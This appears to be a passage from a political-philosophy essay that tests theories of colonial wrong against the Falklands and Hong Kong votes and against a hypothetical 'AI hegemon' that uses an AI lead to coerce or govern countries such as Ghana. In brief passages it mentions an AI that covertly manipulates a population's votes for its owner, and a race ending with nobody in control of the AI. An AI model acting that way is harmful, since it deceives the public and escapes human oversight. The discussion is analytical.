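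Weltman could answer that the real problem was the later loss of freedom. Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and in 2024 a court jailed 45 opposition figures over an unofficial primary election. He might say that if Hong Kong had remained as free as before, its people would have had little to complain about. The case cannot settle this dispute, because Hong Kong's people lost both the chance to decide and, later, many of their freedoms.

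### The Falkland Islands referendum

The Falkland Islands are closer to the case of the invited ruler. Argentina claims them, but Britain governs them as an overseas territory. On 10 and 11 March 2013 the islanders voted on whether to keep that status. According to the South Atlantic Council's *The Falklands Referendum* (2013), 1,513 people voted Yes and three voted No, on a turnout of 92 percent. In the UK Government's *The Falkland Islands Referendum*, the foreign secretary, William Hague, called the result a "definitive act of self determination".

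The vote was free and secret, and it leaves no reasonable doubt that the islanders wanted to keep their link with Britain. That makes it much better evidence than the opinions collected in Hong Kong. It is less useful as evidence of what they would have chosen from a longer list. The organizers considered offering several options but decided against it, partly because the vote might not have produced a majority for any of them. The ballot paper said that if most people voted No, the islands' government would hold a further referendum on the alternatives. Someone who wanted independence therefore had to vote No and hope for a second ballot, and the official material sent to voters discouraged this.

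About 1,650 British citizens with Falkland Islands status could vote, out of a census population of 2,840. Argentina regards the islanders as a transplanted British population with no right to decide who owns the territory. The South Atlantic Council points out that nearly 10 percent of the electorate had been born neither in the islands nor in Britain, and that most of them almost certainly voted Yes too. This counts against seeing the result as merely British settlers choosing Britain. But it does not answer Argentina's claim to the land, because a vote among residents cannot show whether they or their ancestors had a right to settle there.

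For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about places like northern Nigeria. Most of the islanders' families arrived under British rule or chose to join a community already living under it, so the islanders are not a conquered people who came to accept their conqueror.

In Gibraltar, another British territory, voters in 2002 rejected shared British and Spanish sovereignty by 17,900 votes to 187. Gibraltar's government called the referendum while Britain was negotiating with Spain. Voters could reject one proposed change, but the vote did not measure whether they were satisfied with British rule or would have preferred independence.

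The Falklands vote raises a difficulty for Ypi and Valentini. The islanders elect their own assembly but have no seats in the British parliament, which has the final say over them. If unequal political standing is wrong even when people have agreed to it, Britain seems to be wronging the 1,513 people who voted to keep the arrangement. The comparison with a willing slave is unconvincing, because the islanders run most of their own affairs and Britain says it will respect their wishes about their status. If they really can end the arrangement whenever they like, it is hard to see how it wrongs them.

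Pettit would ask what the islanders' freedom depends on. The islands' constitution lets a governor appointed in London act against the advice of elected members on matters such as policing and justice. Britain can also suspend self-government in its overseas territories, as it did in the Turks and Caicos Islands in August 2009 after an inquiry into corruption. It then governed them directly until November 2012.

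## Which accounts would apply to an AI hegemon

Britain can overrule the Falkland Islanders because their constitution allows it. A state with a large enough lead in artificial intelligence might be able to overrule countries much bigger than the Falklands without legal authority. Some people in the AI industry and in American policy circles want the United States and its allies to gain a very large lead, mostly because they fear an autocracy will gain one first.

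### Proposals for a democratic lead

The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In October 2024 he suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of computer chips, keep chips from its adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. In the central passage, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, the coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of AI's benefits ("the carrot") to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer the bargain to fighting "a superior foe". Amodei calls the strategy an "entente", but Tegmark reports that others privately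 call it "hegemony".

Others have made similar appeals. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2025), another founder of Anthropic, called for "decisive action to ensure America prevails", arguing that AI built in democracies would be better for all humanity. In May 2026 Anthropic said it hoped democracies would have "a commanding lead by 2028".

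Amodei has since said more about how a coalition might use its lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he compared a conflict between a country with powerful AI and countries without it to a war between humans and mice. He thought a coalition with "predominance" could contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression, but warned that democratic governments might turn the same tools on their own people. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described a coalition whose members would share chips, economic benefits and defences while each kept "full authority over its own affairs". They would deny chips to adversaries and make clear what countries would lose by staying out. By September he also wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that democracies coordinate this slowdown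 and try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, without the United States losing its lead.

*The Hopium Wars* attacks the entente because Tegmark expects a race to end with nobody in control of the AI. He does not object to powerful states imposing rules on weaker ones. In his own plan, the United States and China would regulate AI at home and then consider "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit".

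The magazine Current Affairs comes closer to an anti-imperial objection. It calls Amodei's division between good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and warns of what an imperialist American government would do with the power he wants to give it. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that authority over dangerous AI should belong to a body wider than any coalition, and that people exposed to the dangers should help write the rules. This argument is very close to Ypi's demand for an equal share in making common rules, and it applies even if the coalition's members are admirable democracies.

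### Four arrangements

An AI hegemon is a state or coalition whose lead in AI lets it impose terms on all other peoples. It could use that lead in very different ways. The hypothetical cases here use Ghana as an example of a country under the hegemon's power, and in all of them the hegemon's AI cures diseases and makes Ghanaians much richer.

- **Power without authority:** the hegemon could force Ghana to do almost anything, but it has no legal right to do so and usually leaves Ghana alone.
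- **Enforcement:** the hegemon forbids other countries to build certain weapons and AI systems, and destroys any data centre that breaks the limits. Ghana decides everything else.
- **Treaty authority:** Ghana and other countries sign a treaty that lets the hegemon make binding rules about AI.
- **Administration:** the hegemon governs Ghana, and AI systems do much of the work of judges, tax officials and police.

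Amodei's coalition would have power over outsiders without authority over them, and its members would have agreements with one another. *The Adolescence of Technology* also suggests some enforcement, since limiting what autocracies do with AI would require more than making them an offer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes full enforcement, in which a state uses a decisive lead to stop every other AI programme by threats or war.

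The verdicts in the table are inferences from the conditions each account sets for colonial rule. Writers on AI have already applied Pettit's idea of domination to government by AI, but the rest of his row is an inference. As before, each objection is that the rule would be wrong in one respect.

| Account | What it would object to | What would answer the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ypi | Enforcement, administration, and a treaty signed under threat | Free consent and an equal share in making the rules |
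| Valentini | Administration without a vote | Equal political status for everyone the hegemon governs |
| Weltman | Any arrangement with unjust results | A fair distribution of AI's benefits |
| Stilz | Administration that most people do not freely endorse | Endorsement that people can withdraw |
| Ferguson and Veneziani | Enforcement and administration | A valid transfer of the right to make laws |
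| Pettit | All four | Enough shared control that the hegemon cannot interfere at will |
| Renzo | Administration, and perhaps enforcement | A right to end the hegemon's control |
| Margalit and Raz | Administration of a group that wants its own state | A free choice by the group |
| Agrawal and Buchanan | Any arrangement that treats people as unable to run their own lives | Rules that treat everyone as equally competent |

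### Power that the hegemon does not use

On Pettit's definition, the hegemon can dominate Ghana without ever giving it an order. A big enough lead in AI might remove most of the deterrents that keep a strong country like France from invading a weak one like Luxembourg. If drones replaced soldiers and cyberattacks could switch off Ghana's defences, the hegemon could interfere in Ghana with hardly any loss, difficulty or opposition, which is Pettit's extreme case of domination. Amodei thinks a three-year lead could put one army in the position of Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

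Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He may be right, in which case the hegemon would be more like France than like Amodei's marines. But on the republican view, as Pettit sets it out, any degree of domination takes away some freedom, so Ghana would still have a complaint, though a smaller one.

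Generosity does not remove the objection either. Pettit counts non-domination among the goods that people have only if they would keep them even if others turned hostile or indifferent. A hegemon might fill Ghana's hospitals with medicines its AI designed, but the supply could stop within a week if the hegemon's voters elected a government that dislikes Ghana.

The accounts that require colonial rule apply less here, because the hegemon makes no laws for Ghana and the two countries share no institutions whose terms could be unequal. Renzo would add that Ghanaians still make their own decisions, even if they make some out of fear. Vrousalis, who counts informal empire as imperialism, would object once the hegemon used its power to steer Ghana's politics. Ghana does not seem to be a colony in this case, but its independence seems to be worth less than it was. Nkrumah's complaint that a flag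 and an anthem are not enough would fit this case well.

Amodei's main argument creates a difficulty for republicans. If some state will gain an overwhelming lead whatever anyone does, stopping the democracies would only give Ghana a worse master. A republican can accept that the democracies should win in that case and still say that Ghana has a complaint against them. The premise is doubtful, though. Tegmark thinks the winner would lose control of its AI, and if governments can agree to slow down, as Amodei now proposes, they have some control over the size of anyone's lead.

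### Limits on other countries' AI

Suppose the hegemon tells Ghana not to train AI systems above a certain size and watches its data centres by satellite. A defender of the hegemon might say that this is not rule, just as a man who takes a gun from a dangerous neighbour does not govern him. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, but it would be strange to say that Israel had begun to rule Iraq.

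A permanent system of limits is different because Ghana would have to keep obeying a general rule, under surveillance and the threat of punishment. Ypi allows a political association to be as narrow as a council that allots fishing on a river, so this system seems to qualify. Its terms are unequal if the hegemon writes the rule alone and exempts itself. Tegmark's plan has the same fault, because two governments would impose the rule on everyone else.

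Ypi's account still gives the hegemon's case some support, because the risk that AI could help someone make a new plague is a much better reason for common rules than a merchant's wish for a new market. A government that refused even to discuss the danger would be acting badly, and self-defence might justify stopping a particular project that threatened millions of people. But self-defence would not entitle the hegemon to decide alone and permanently what every other country may build.

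On Renzo's account, the verdict depends on how much the limits affect Ghana's other decisions. Ghanaians would still deliberate freely about schools, roads and taxes. A ban on nuclear weapons barely affects such decisions, and a narrow ban on the most dangerous AI might not affect them much either. But if most schools, hospitals and tax offices come to run on AI, a hegemon that decides which systems Ghana may build will influence all of them. It would then be close to controlling a large part of Ghana's decisions. If it openly claimed a right to that control, it would also meet Renzo's revised test, on which a colonizer treats a people as if they had no right against outside control.

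Nobody has taken Ghana's land, so Moore's objection to settlement does not apply, though it could if the hegemon wanted Ghana's minerals or sites for its own power stations. Ferguson and Veneziani could object even without that, because a foreign ban on data centres overrides the authority of a territory's owners to make its laws. Their comparison with property also suggests a limit to this objection, since owning a field does not give anyone a right to make nerve gas in it. The territorial view is therefore strongest against restrictions that go beyond safety, such as a ban that protects the hegemon's companies from Ghanaian competitors.

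### Signing a treaty with a hegemon

Margalit and Raz would let Ghanaians bind themselves by treaty even if they chose badly, and Ferguson and Veneziani would accept a valid transfer of lawmaking rights. But anyone who negotiates with an AI hegemon knows what it could do to them if they refused, so a treaty with one may not be freely made.

Amodei's coalition would offer other countries the benefits of AI while holding military superiority over them, which on Ypi's view makes the offer a threat. If the coalition promised to use that superiority only for defence, the offer would be less threatening, but Ghana would have to trust the promise. Not every treaty between unequal states is coerced, and Luxembourg signs agreements with France without fear. One test is what would happen if Ghana refused. If the hegemon would leave Ghana as it was, the offer is real. If Ghana's banks and hospitals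 already depended on the hegemon's AI and would lose it after a refusal, the bargaining would resemble the trade in guns and alcohol that Ypi condemned.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, openly recommends pressure. He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. A mutual deal reached under that threat could satisfy Ypi's standard for how an association should run, but not for how it should begin. The pressure also seems less objectionable against China, which can make threats of its own, than it would against Ghana.

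If the coalition shares AI's benefits in exchange for support, it must be willing to withhold some of them from countries that do not support it. Amodei does not propose withholding medicines, but suppose a government rejected the coalition's terms and its people went without a new malaria treatment as a result. The children who died would have had no part in the decision. Weltman could welcome the coalition's lead and still object to using it this way.

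It also matters who signs on a country's behalf. Amodei would admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they met the coalition's standards, and some of their governments may not represent their people. On Stilz's view, a dictator's signature would not show that his subjects endorsed the hegemon's authority. A referendum would be better evidence, especially if people could vote again later.

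Lanoszka, in *Beyond Consent and Coercion*, thinks relations between strong and weak states should be judged by whether the weaker state's freedom depends on what the stronger one happens to want, and whether the weaker state can leave peacefully by its own decision, rather than by the balance of consent and coercion. This helps with the treaty, because even a people that signed under pressure could free itself later if it had a real right to leave.

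However, a safety treaty is hard to combine with an easy exit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A hegemon that feared dangerous AI would want to prevent a similar sequence. One solution is to let Ghana end the hegemon's authority but not escape the limits, which would then pass to an international body of the kind Ryan has in mind. A hegemon concerned only with safety would have little reason to refuse, provided that the new body could do the job.

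### Government by machine

On most of the accounts, the hegemon's administration of Ghana would be wrong for the same reasons a human governor's would be. But AI would also change some of the facts these accounts rely on.

Stilz starts from the fact that states depend on ordinary people's cooperation. Amodei observes that this dependence restrains autocrats, because human beings carry out their orders and some will refuse to do terrible things. AI could remove this limit on cruelty. Even under a kind hegemon, it would also leave less of what Stilz values. If software assessed the taxes and drones kept order, Ghanaians would no longer sustain their institutions together, and they could hardly see the result as their own creation. They might approve of it only as a sort of insurance company, which is how Einstein reportedly saw his state.

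The same change affects Renzo's distinction between colonization and annexation. If machines kept Ghana's institutions running, Ghanaians might lose their collective agency altogether, a condition that Renzo associates with annexation and compares to a coma.

Renzo's comparison with hypnosis, however, could become almost literal. Amodei worries that an AI that talked to people every day for years could brainwash many of them into any ideology its owner chose. Ghanaians might then hold free elections and vote as the hegemon wished, without knowing why. This would subvert their authorship more completely than a governor's veto. But if the hegemon did this secretly and claimed no right to, it would not be colonial on Renzo's account, even with the revised test. That is a good reason to doubt that legal authority matters as much as he thinks.

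*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether people can be coerced through the values that developers build into an AI. Its example is a self-driving car that will not go above a certain speed, which makes people go slower without commanding them to. Colonial laws usually left people the option of disobeying. In 1930, Indians protested against the British salt tax by making salt illegally and going to prison for it. If an AI administration could make an unjust law physically impossible to break, Ghanaians would lose that form of protest, and the hegemon would lose an important sign that they rejected its rule.

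*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's standard to AI. It concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions, and that people would find it hard to share control over an agent far more capable than they are. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that people need ways to hold both algorithms and their developers to account. In Ghana's case, the developer would probably be a foreign company. Pettit says no people should be at the mercy of a multinational corporation any more than of another state. Amodei himself mentions the East India Company as a warning about what AI companies could become.

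*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Morgan Luck whose title suggests that being dominated by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". A republican can accept this and still call it domination. The question is then whether the domination would be bad enough to refuse, as with the colony that gained fifteen years of life, except that AI may offer far more than fifteen years.

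### Safety and contempt

Whether Agrawal and Buchanan's account applies depends on why the hegemon limits other peoples. If it thinks nobody can yet be trusted with some kind of AI, and so doesn't build it either, it makes no assumption about any particular people's competence. But a hegemon that keeps the AI for itself has to explain why it alone can be trusted with it.

Amodei and Clark explain this by the difference between political systems. Amodei says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI and have no say in what it does. Clark thinks that AI from authoritarian countries will carry authoritarian values whatever its builders personally prefer. Neither claims that other peoples are incapable or compares them to children, and Agrawal and Buchanan would find little to object to in this reasoning.

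But Ghana is a democracy, so the hegemon would need another reason to deny it an equal say. It might argue that Ghanaian data centres are too easy to hack. That could be true, and a bank that refuses to store gold in an unlocked building does not insult the building's owner. The argument becomes more suspect if nobody says what standard would be enough, or if the hegemon alone decides whether Ghana has met it. Mill and the League of Nations also said that subject peoples would one day be ready to govern themselves. If the hegemon published a standard, let an outside judge apply it and helped Ghana meet it, that would be strong evidence that it was worried about hackers and did not think of Ghanaians as its wards.

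The hegemon could also make a new version of the old argument by saying that its AI makes better decisions than any human being, including its own citizens, so putting the AI in charge insults nobody. But Agrawal and Buchanan object to treating people as unable to manage their own affairs, and people can be able to do something even if a machine does it better. A woman whose accountant understands money much better than she does is still entitled to decide how to spend hers. The insult would be obvious if the hegemon's own citizens could vote to switch the AI off and Ghanaians could not.

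### Control that the hegemon cannot take back

The republican objection is the hardest to meet, because the hegemon keeps its power whatever it promises. Wood argues in *Republican International Relations* that individuals may be free from domination only if all nations become equally powerful or a global sovereign protects the weak ones. Neither option is attractive here, because equal power would mean giving every government the most dangerous AI, and a global sovereign with that AI would itself be a hegemon unless the people under it could control it.

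Partial measures are more promising. Amodei suggests giving courts or a legal panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, so that a president could not turn them against Americans. His September plan would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. Both ideas are meant to protect people from their own governments and companies, but a coalition could extend them to other countries. Ghana, India and Brazil could sit on a council that had to approve any use of the hegemon's weapons against another state, and could send their own evaluators to check that nobody had tampered with the switch.

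The hegemon built the system, so it could probably find a way around the council eventually. To discourage that, the other countries would also need some computing power under their own control, and perhaps a veto over supplies that the hegemon's chip factories depend on. Ghana would still be much weaker than the hegemon, as Luxembourg is than France, but the hegemon could no longer interfere with Ghana whenever it liked.
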